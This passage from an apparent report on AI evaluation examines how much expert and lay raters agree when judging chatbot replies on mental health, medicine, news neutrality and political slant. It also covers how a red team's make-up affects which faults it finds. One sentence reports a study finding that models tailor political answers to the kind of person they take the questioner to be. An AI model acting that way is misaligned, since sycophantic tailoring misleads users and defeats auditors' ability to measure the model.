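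In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. One put safety first, asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. Another cared most about engagement, because a person who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and never try again. The third emphasised culture and how little information a chatbot has about the user's life. This cultural psychiatrist insisted on a reminder that the chatbot was an AI and gave 92% of the replies a 2 on boundaries.

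Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which more training couldn't reconcile.

### From interviews to an automated judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Most of them work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in showing that the method works.

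The company starts by interviewing senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Interviewers show them real answers from AI models and ask what they noticed, what comparisons they made and what would have changed their minds. A small group inside the company looks for the steps the experts have in common and writes them up as "editorial standards", each with a rating scale and a space for the judge's reasons.

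Other experts then use the standards to label answers, without seeing one another's labels. If alpha is below 0.67, senior experts look for ambiguities and revise the standards. Once the standards are final, engineers build an automated judge and adjust it until it reproduces the experts' labels about as well as another expert would, or stops improving.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that rewriting won't resolve every disagreement, because reasonable experts can differ deeply. In these cases the company asks a larger group to decide, and takes a majority vote if the group can't agree. The automated judge then learns a single label for the answer, as it would if the experts had been unanimous.

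Forum AI chose news for its first test. Judges sorted each source that a chatbot cited into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and marked whether a state controlled the outlet. They used a flowchart to judge whether each answer was neutral. They first identified the kind of question the user had asked, then applied the rules for that kind to reach a yes-or-no verdict. If an answer wasn't neutral, they also decided whether it leaned left, right or neither way.

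Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards labelled each set of answers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 for the type of source, 0.69 for state control, 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for political lean. The samples were small, with about 160 answers for neutrality and 100 for lean. The 95% interval for neutrality runs from 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the company's own minimum.

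The automated judge matched the experts' final neutrality labels with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. In another test, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to invent their own way of rating sources. Forum AI's judge scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, on a scale where chance is 0, while the agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. But the company's experts had decided what counted as a bad source, and the agents had never seen their labels. The test is good evidence that a capable model can't guess Forum AI's standards, but not that the standards are right.

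The company doesn't claim that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best. It also says a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different targets. A test with two raters using one panel's standards can't rule that out.

### Why the results differ

Forum AI's experts had less to decide than the psychiatrists did. Someone who knows the six source types can usually tell a scholarly source from a commercial one. A psychiatrist choosing between a 3 and a 4 for empathy has to weigh how warm a reply is, how often it validates the user's feelings and whether it sounds sincere. The psychiatrists seem to have relied heavily on overall impressions. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, even though a severe harm can be very unlikely.

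Forum AI also revised its standards whenever experts disagreed too much, whereas Jafari and colleagues held one calibration session and then measured agreement. The choice of answers also affected agreement. Forum AI added extra examples of rare categories, which increases the variation that alpha depends on, while the psychiatrists read replies from four models that seldom produced anything dangerous. Their harm scores clustered near the safe end of the scale, which lowers alpha.

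The subjects also differed, but that alone can't explain the gap, because other clinicians have agreed well about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians reading each one. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. Fixed rules then turned their answers into ratings on five dimensions, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". Alpha was 0.77.

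Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 17% of comparisons (229 of 1,350), down from 57% in Spring Health's earlier round, which the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* describes. Spring Health improved the training and the rubric between rounds, but it also changed the clinicians and the conversations, so the improvements may not explain the whole drop.

The new rubric also settles whether a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI, a question that divided the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. A chatbot that never does so is rated "suboptimal" on boundaries, and clinicians must mark the disclosure as missing even if they think it is unnecessary.

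Specific items can also magnify a disagreement. The worst item determines the rating for its whole dimension, so two clinicians who differ on one item can rate the dimension at opposite extremes. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

Asking yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. HealthBench, a large test of medical answers from AI models, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which means they agreed on 77.5%. But the physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree on 64.6% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,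 the physicians' agreement is therefore only about 0.36, or (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646).

The agreement rate among clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI is hard to interpret for the same reason. They agreed 71 to 77% of the time, according to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, but correcting this for chance would require knowing how often they gave each verdict.

Here are the four studies in order of agreement:

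| Judges and material | What each judge decided | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists on replies to people in distress | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Physicians on medical answers | Whether an answer met a criterion | About 0.36 |
| Spring Health's clinicians on suicide risk | 30 specific items | 0.77 |
| Forum AI's experts on news | One of two, three or six categories | 0.65 to 0.83 |

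Agreement was higher where the designers had settled more of the hard questions in advance. Four studies with different subjects can't prove that this caused the higher agreement. A fairer test would have two groups of psychiatrists rate the same replies, one group using five-point scales and the other using specific items.

### Missing patients and longer replies

HealthBench also suggests that missing information and unclear wording make experts disagree more than open medical questions do. Physicians had separately decided, as a group, how much uncertainty each conversation contained. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the uncertainty came from missing information or unclear wording, 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

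This fits what the engagement-minded psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues. Raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical standards could score a reply differently because one pictures a lonely teenager and the other a man with a supportive wife. A developer could reduce this disagreement by giving judges a short description of the user, but that probably wouldn't remove most of it, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the disagreement in HealthBench.

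Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that some physicians judged more severely than others. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as noise in physicians' judgement, because the statistical model has no term for the quality of each answer. The paper is therefore mistaken in treating this remainder mostly as noise.

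Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries most when they read GPT-5's replies, and their scores there were 0.92 points from their average. Bentley and colleagues noticed during practice that clinicians were less consistent about chatbots that gave longer replies covering more topics. A developer who found good agreement on an older model would therefore need to measure it again on a new model that writes differently.

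### What a negative alpha shows

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in severity between judges can also push alpha below zero. In the invented scores, judges A and B ranked five answers identically, but alpha was only 0.44 because B was one point stricter. If B had been two points stricter, alpha would have been 1 − 4/3.47, or −0.15.

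The study's other statistic, a version of the ICC, shows that differences in the judges' severity were a large part of the explanation. It can be positive only if the judges' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together, and it was positive for all eight factors, including the four with negative alphas. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' average scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, a gap large enough to lower alpha even though their rankings weren't opposed.

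Removing that gap would still leave poor agreement. The three averages have a variance of 0.82. If each psychiatrist's own scores had a variance of about 0.5, the ICC without the gaps between averages would be 0.087 × (0.82 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.23. Jafari and colleagues have released the scores, so the exact figure can be calculated. They also report that when the safety-first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 on boundaries, the cultural psychiatrist gave it 2 in 96% of cases. But the cultural psychiatrist gave 2 to 92% of all replies, so the safety-first psychiatrist's score made little difference.

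Jafari and colleagues conclude that the cultural psychiatrist considered the replies both inadequate and dangerous, but this depends on which way the harm scales run. This psychiatrist gave low scores for quality but the highest scores for severity of harm (4.73 on average) and likelihood of harm (4.78), and Jafari and colleagues interpret higher scores on these scales as more harm. However, in the rubric in their appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, and when describing their method they say that 5 is best on every factor. If the psychiatrists used the rubric as printed, the cultural psychiatrist thought the replies were safer than either colleague did.

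That could still be a coherent view, since a reply can be harmless and not much help, but it isn't the view the paper describes. In the interview, this psychiatrist said the harm was often a missed opportunity to direct someone to appropriate help. An analyst also couldn't correct this psychiatrist's severity by adding a point to every score, because the harm scores were already the highest of the three.

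The interviews are better evidence than the negative alpha that the experts apply different standards. Even so, some of the dispute over boundaries may come from the rubric. It defines a score of 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and also strays into diagnosis or treatment, so no score fits a reply that has no disclaimer but avoids both. The cultural psychiatrist gave such replies a 2, while the safety-first psychiatrist scored them higher.

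Two questions could replace that scale: "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help?" The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about how much the reminder matters, but the developer would know what they disagreed about.

On the other seven factors, it is harder to tell whether the psychiatrists' disagreement reflects different philosophies or noise, because none of them scored the same reply twice. Experts can be inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the psychiatrists were that inconsistent, much of their disagreement would be noise, and averaging their scores would reduce it.

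### How many psychiatrists would be enough

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average becomes as judges join the panel:

reliability of k judges' average = k × ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

Across all eight factors, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one psychiatrist was 0.269. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.52 for three psychiatrists, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.75, the threshold for excellent agreement, would take 9 psychiatrists. It would take 32 on boundaries, where the ICC for one psychiatrist was 0.087.

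These numbers are rough because they come from only three psychiatrists. If a colleague who shared the safety-first view had replaced the cultural psychiatrist, the ICC for boundaries would probably have been much higher and the required panel much smaller. The formula also assumes that new judges come from the same pool as the old ones.

The average score from 32 psychiatrists may be reliable but still not mean much. Suppose a reply suggests professional help but has no disclaimer. Half the psychiatrists apply the cultural psychiatrist's standard and give it a 2, and the other half apply the safety-first standard and give it a 4. The average is 3, and a second panel of the same size would probably get a similar result. But the rubric defines a 3 as a reply that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", and is still a little too directive. The reply they rated has no disclaimer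 and isn't too directive, so the average doesn't describe it.

The large panel has in fact measured how common each standard is among psychiatrists. If three-quarters of them held the safety-first view, the same reply would score 3.5. A developer might want to know how many hold each view, but could find out more cheaply by asking the psychiatrists whether they require a reminder.

Averaging scores makes more sense for active listening, since nothing in the interviews suggests a comparable conflict over it, and 8 psychiatrists would be enough. Jafari and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring reliability for each factor before deciding how to combine the scores, and using declared standards where reliability is low.

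### Agreement or conformity

A developer could instead train the three psychiatrists for longer. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would help, because after enough discussion the scores might reflect group conformity instead of independent judgement. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their study. All six clinicians worked for one company, which may have given them the same habits and the same rules for managing risk. They also had intensive training, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations.

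Suppose the safety-first and cultural psychiatrists talked for a week and then both gave a 2 to every reply that lacked a reminder. The cultural psychiatrist may have persuaded the safety-first one by describing an isolated user who had come to treat the chatbot as a therapist. The safety-first psychiatrist may instead still think the rule is silly but apply it because the job requires it, or he may have given in to a more confident colleague. Agreement would rise by the same amount in each case, but only persuasion by a good argument would give an outsider reason to think the reminder matters.

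To find out which had happened, a developer could ask the psychiatrists privately, before and after the training, how they would score the reply without a rubric. If the safety-first psychiatrist's private score stayed at 4, the training had taught him a convention. The developer could also give the rubric to experts who had never met the group and so would feel no pressure from its members.

Forum AI did something close to this by testing its standards on experts who hadn't helped write them. Their agreement came from the written standards, and group pressure can't easily explain it. But experts can apply a rule they disagree with. Under Forum AI's standards, when a user asks a chatbot to argue for one side, the chatbot is neutral if it does so faithfully and fails if it refuses. An expert who thinks chatbots should never write one-sided political arguments could still apply this rule perfectly.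 The alpha of 0.72 is therefore evidence that the neutrality rules are fairly clear, but not that experts accept them.

Conventions are still useful. If every judge marks down a missing reminder, a developer can compare two models fairly on that point, even if some judges think the reminder is pointless. But the developer could describe the result unfairly. Both psychiatrists could accept the statement "The chatbot doesn't say that it is an AI", but saying that it "has poor boundaries" takes a side in their disagreement. Conventions also change. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes Spring Health's test, predicts that the rubric will keep evolving as the consensus about best practice does, so a chatbot could lose its "best practice" rating even if its behaviour stays the same.

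The best test of whether calibration makes experts more accurate, or only makes them agree, would use two panels that never meet. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and they call for replication with other panels. A developer could recruit one panel there and another in, say, India, give both the same replies, and let each panel discuss and revise its rubric until its members agreed. Then the panels would swap replies and score them. If both had independently decided that a chatbot must remind people it is an AI, that would be some evidence that the rule is good. If they had reached opposite rules, the high alphas within each panel would only show that each had developed its own custom.

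## Whether a judge's community changes the verdict

Researchers who compare communities' verdicts on AI have mostly used lay raters, recruited for their background rather than professional skill. Fewer studies compare groups of trained experts. In both kinds of study, average verdicts often differ between communities, sometimes by a lot, but a judge's community poorly predicts that judge's individual verdicts.

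### Agreement inside and outside a group

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited a deliberately varied group of 123 Americans to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The replies came from 350 short conversations in which other people had tried to provoke the chatbot. Every rater read all 350 and answered 16 questions about each, such as whether the last reply could help someone cause serious harm. A single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". Most datasets of this kind had only three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 called the conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time.

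Later that year, many of the same researchers proposed a way to test whether the members of a group judge alike. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, first calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the members. They then calculate a similar figure for pairs made up of one member and one outsider, and divide the first by the second:

group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

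A result above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders, while a result below 1 means they agree less, which suggests that the label covers people who don't belong together. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often a random group gives a result as extreme as the real one.

These are the groups in the DICES data whose results were statistically significant:

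| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Group association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men called nearly three conversations safe for each one they called unsafe, compared with about two for the raters as a whole. Theirs was the only group ratio that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many groups at once, and the group had only nine raters.

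The ratios also make the differences look bigger than they are. An alpha of 0.218 means two white men disagreed 78% as often as chance would predict, while a white man and someone else disagreed 83% as often. Sharing both race and sex removed only about a twentieth of the disagreement. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, had an alpha far below the usual minimum of 0.67.

Which group looks most united depends on the statistic. Measured by alpha, Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other racial group did, and white raters were among the least united. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular verdict on each conversation, white raters were the most united.

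GRASP can also miss a difference in strictness. Suppose each member of one group flags a random 40% of replies, and each outsider flags a random 20%. The group is twice as strict, but its members agree with one another no better than chance, and no better than they agree with outsiders, so GRASP would show no group effect. This is one possible reason age made no significant difference in the DICES data, but affected chatbot rankings more than politics or ethnicity did in the comparison by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow. Another is that DICES had only 27 raters in its oldest group.

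Prabhakaran and colleagues also asked more than 4,000 people from 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments rather than AI output. In six of the eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with others from their own region than with outsiders, so region mattered more consistently here than race did in DICES. But agreement within regions was very low, with alphas from 0.087 to 0.143. The highest group association was 2.2 (0.137 divided by 0.061), for people over 50 in the region around China. Two people in that group disagreed 86% as often as chance would predict, compared with 94% for one of them and an outsider.

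A judge's role made a much larger difference than race or sex. In-house safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, with one expert giving a verdict and five others checking it. Their label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Some of that gap may come from the voting rule, since a conversation that 45% of the raters call unsafe can still get a majority verdict of "safe". The experts also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they know which replies its policy forbids. A rater who has never seen the policy might call a forbidden reply safe even if they share the experts' view of harm.

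### Physicians, equity specialists and patients

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues at Google (2024) compared two kinds of trained expert. They asked physicians and health equity specialists to look for six kinds of bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. The biases included stereotypes, inaccuracy about some groups of people, and failure to correct a prejudiced assumption in the question. Members of the public also judged some of the answers.

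On a set of 240 questions, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bias, physicians flagged bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity specialists in 22.0%. A developer who required a rate below 10% would pass the model on the physicians' ratings but fail it on the equity specialists'.

The gap disappeared on EquityMedQA, a larger collection of provocative questions, where physicians flagged 14.1% and equity specialists 12.6%. On a set of ordinary health searches, physicians flagged more than the specialists. Because the specialists weren't consistently stricter, subtracting a constant from their scores wouldn't fix the difference. What would fix it is unclear, because 100 of the 240 mixed questions also belong to EquityMedQA.

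Both groups also compared how Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor answered ordinary health searches. Physicians saw a difference in bias in 4.0% of comparisons, while equity specialists saw one in 21.3%. When they saw a difference, both groups usually favoured Med-PaLM 2 (about 73% of the time for physicians and 91% for specialists).

One result looks more like a difference in the judges' standards. Pfohl and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or income, and asked physicians and equity specialists whether the ideal answers should differ. The equity specialists were more likely to say yes. If both patients get the same answer, it will lose marks with a judge who thinks a poorer patient needs different advice, but not with one who thinks medicine should ignore income.

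The lay raters reported bias more often than either group of experts. Younger lay raters reported more bias than older ones, and Black lay raters more than white ones, but men and women didn't differ significantly. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the overall rate may be high because the public brings a wider range of experience, or because people flag an answer to be safe when they lack the knowledge to judge it. A developer could tell these explanations apart by asking raters for their reasons and having experts check any factual claims in them.

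The experts missed things as well. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended older kidney function formulas, which adjust for race, over the newer recommended ones, which don't. Better information could correct these errors, and adding a second profession to the panel didn't lead a majority of either group to notice them.

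The gap between the professions also depended on the rule for combining verdicts. It grew when Pfohl and colleagues counted an answer as biased if any rater flagged it, and shrank when they required a majority. A majority rule therefore makes two professions look more alike than their members are.

### What Republicans and Democrats call slanted

Since 2025, the US government has required the language models its agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. If Republicans and Democrats disagree about which answers are neutral, a company could win or lose a contract because of who judged its model.

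The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this on lay raters in 2025. They put 30 contentious questions, including whether to keep the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 judgements in total.

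Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. One answer that people placed on the left, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A person can support abolition and still notice that the answer makes only one side's case.

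The researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did in all five models shown, while Democrats saw a left slant in three of them. Elsewhere in the essay, Hall overstates this result by writing that even Democrats agreed that almost all models lean left.

On average, the two parties disagree more about how much models lean than about which way. If the gap is the same for every model, it won't change how the models rank, just like any other difference in severity between judges. But it could decide a government contract, because that depends on whether a model counts as neutral. For the two models in which Democrats saw no left slant, the answer may depend on the judge's party.

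Averages for whole models can also hide disagreement, because two parties could give a model the same average while objecting to different answers. The 18 questions are better evidence of agreement, because both parties saw the same slant on each one. On the other 12, they either saw little slant or didn't see the same one.

When people rated the quality of answers, Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse was true for left-leaning answers. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Some of this may be circular if the same people rated both quality and slant, because someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted.

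People, especially Republicans, saw less left slant in a model's answers when it was told to be neutral. Republicans and Democrats therefore probably disagree less about the slant of answers that present both sides. A politically mixed panel is most useful for judging answers that present only one side.

People's judgements of slant also depend on what they have heard about a model. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT and then rated its politics. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. But when the researchers told participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their side, more people in both parties thought so, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant. Republicans may therefore have been more suspicious partly because right-wing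 media had already told them about "woke AI". Hiding the models' names, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did, prevents a model's reputation from affecting its score but can't remove suspicion of AI in general.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political even-handedness in which an AI model is the judge. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), based on faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or inflaming the user. OpenAI found that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative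 ones.

OpenAI reported no scores from people of different parties. It says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. The sessions could reveal complaints that its rubric leaves out, but without scores from each party, nobody can tell whether Republicans and Democrats would accept GPT-5's verdicts.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether AI models help opposing political sides equally well. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing positions, such as two requests for essays on healthcare policy, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

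Grok's score on Anthropic's test contrasts sharply with Hall's late-summer results, in which ordinary Americans rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both could be right, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still give a one-sided answer when someone asks whether to abolish it. Anthropic's test measures whether the essays are equally good, while the surveys measured whether people saw a slant in the answer. A buyer who requires neutrality has to decide which of the two to require.

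Anthropic checked the results by using other models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that models are much more consistent than people.

These raw figures include agreement by chance, which would be about 82% here because the six models' scores averaged about 90%. If the pairs in the check were typical, agreement of 92% is only a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

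Graders can also be consistent without being impartial, and Anthropic didn't report the human graders' politics. If most of the disagreement among them were between Republicans and Democrats, the automated graders would be more consistent because they apply a single view where the parties differ. Anthropic could check this by recruiting graders from each party and publishing how often each group agrees with Claude.

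Hall objects to companies grading themselves. He argues that a model may not detect its own slant, and that the public won't trust the grades anyway. He reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He wants companies to rely on the public's judgement and warns against letting experts impose one view of what counts as evidence or truth.

But Hall also co-wrote the Forum AI paper, in which selected experts define neutrality and an automated judge applies their rules. The two methods could easily give different results. If a user asks for the case against immigration and gets it, the answer is neutral under Forum AI's rules, but a survey respondent might well call it slanted. The rules are better for judging whether the chatbot did what the user wanted, while the survey is better for predicting whether the public will trust it.

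Other tests give models a political quiz designed for people. These tests work poorly when models decline to answer, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did in the quizzes described in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that such tests partly record the model adapting to the kind of person it takes the questioner to be, so they may also measure the wrong thing.

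When panel members write their own questions, their verdicts may differ because the chatbot gave them different answers. A Republican and a Democrat, for example, may disagree about a chatbot even though they apply the same standard. To check whether their standards differ, a developer can have each of them also score a transcript of the other's conversation.

### Groups and individuals

A large difference between groups can be of little use for predicting a single verdict. On the mixed medical questions, equity specialists flagged bias nearly three times as often as physicians, but the best guess about any one specialist's verdict is still "no bias". If the two groups had given equal numbers of verdicts, the judge's profession would have accounted for only about 4% of the variation. (The overall rate would be 14.9%, so the total variance would be 0.149 × 0.851 = 0.127. Each group's rate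 is 7.1 points from that average, so the variance between groups would be 0.071² = 0.005.) The rest comes from differences between the answers, differences between individual judges, and noise.

Earlier research on toxic comments similarly found that raters' past scores predicted their verdicts much better than their demographic groups did. How much a judge's community matters depends on the number of judges, although some researchers conclude that it hardly matters. In a large panel, individual differences average out but a difference between communities remains.

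Suppose that two communities' average scores differ by 0.3 points, and that judges within each community typically differ from its average by 1 point. The variance between communities is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the variance within them is 1. For a panel of n judges from one community, the variance that comes from individuals falls to 1/n, while the variance between communities stays the same:

share due to community = 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 1/n)

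| Judges on each panel | Share of the variation between panels' scores that is due to community |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 69% |

A developer hiring three judges should focus mostly on the individuals and test each one on sample answers first, whereas a developer hiring a hundred should focus on which communities they come from. Panels of clinicians tend to be small and surveys of the public large, which may be one reason surveys find clearer group differences.

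The findings about race, age and party all come from lay raters. The comparisons that involve trained experts are between professions or roles, such as physicians and equity specialists, or Google's safety staff and the DICES raters. A Republican and a Democratic expert may not differ as much as two survey respondents from those parties do. Training might reduce the difference by giving them the same procedure, or it might leave them equally far apart and more confident. Forum AI's method would be a good way to find out. A researcher could recruit experts from each party, give them the same flowchart, and compare agreement within the parties with agreement between them.

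### Different people with the same reasons

Developers often recruit a varied panel because they hope its members will notice different things. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) explain in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* why this may not work. They distinguish group diversity, or who is represented, from epistemic diversity, the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning on offer. If three groups each know several useful things and someone takes one item from each, all three groups are represented equally, but most of what they know is missing.

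The experiments tested AI models, so applying the distinction to a panel of judges is an analogy, but a reasonable one. In one experiment, models asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published about 200 others. Similarly, a developer could hire judges from five countries, train them on the same rubric, and get five people who look for the same faults. If the rubric has no item about whether calling a crisis line could bring the police, a judge who knows about that danger has nowhere to record it.

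Trained experts with different professional backgrounds can reach the same verdict. In one small example, four out of five physicians and four out of five equity specialists did not flag the false claim about skin thickness. Even experts with similar training can disagree, as when the three psychiatrists who had all trained in the United States each gave a different account of what makes a good reply.

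Background is still a sensible place to start looking for different reasoning, because some knowledge comes from living in a particular community. Kirsten and colleagues accept that group diversity and epistemic diversity can overlap for this reason. But a developer could also check for different reasoning directly, by giving every candidate for the panel the same twenty replies and asking them to write down what is wrong with each. If two candidates from different countries make the same objections, hiring both adds little to the list of faults the panel can find. A third candidate from one of those countries would add more if they made an objection that neither of the others had thought of, provided it holds up when the others examine it.

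## Whether the make-up of a red team changes what it finds

Unlike raters, red teamers choose what to test, so they find a fault only if one of them thinks to look for it, gets the model to produce it, and recognises it. A person's background could affect each step. A rater who has never feared the police may mark down a reply that recommends a crisis line once a colleague explains why an undocumented migrant might be afraid to call. If she were a red teamer, she would probably never write the message that prompts such a reply, so her colleague would have no chance to point out the problem.

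An unusual member can matter much more on a red team than on a scoring panel, because one person who finds a fault is enough to put it in the report, while one score out of ten has only a tenth of the weight in the average. Suppose that half of all migrants would think of testing the advice about crisis lines, but only one in a hundred other people would. A team of ten non-migrants has a 10% chance of testing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Replacing one of them with a migrant raises the chance to 54% (1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.5), and a team of only non-migrants would need about 78 members to match that. These numbers are invented, and the actual benefit depends on how far apart the two probabilities are.

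### Attackers and raters from the targeted group

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared how members of a group and outsiders find and score faults. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google, recruited 313 people in the United States, who produced and rated 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot.

A program randomly filled in each red teamer's instructions, which specified a rule the chatbot should break, how hard to push, and a use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks, and people outside it carried out the rest.

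Two raters then judged on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. When an attack targeted a group, the raters normally belonged to that group, but the researchers had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a third verdict.

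| | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% |
| Raters: stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% |
| Attackers: broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attackers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% |

When each rule was considered separately, members and outsiders showed a statistically significant difference only in their ratings of hate speech. For both rules together, members flagged 45% of conversations and outsiders 39%, a difference that was also significant. The paper's main text gives the outsiders' figure as 30%, but its tables don't support that. Even 39% looks too low, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of the separate rates, so the true gap is probably nearer four points than six.

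Also, only 17% of these conversations had both member and outsider raters. Comparing verdicts on those conversations alone would be a better test, because both groups read the same text.

In the sample that the researchers read closely, members and outsiders tended to object to different things, so members weren't simply stricter. Members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to the group indirectly or used a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass, and readier to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer.

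Members and outsiders had similar success rates as attackers, and chance could explain both of the differences in the table. Weidinger and colleagues' result suggests that outsiders can provoke a known kind of fault about as well as members can. But the outsiders' instructions specified what to provoke, such as stereotypes about Asian women, so the experiment didn't test how many outsiders would have looked for these faults without being told.

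Success rates also can't show whether two teams found the same faults. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches, and their simplest formula could be used here:

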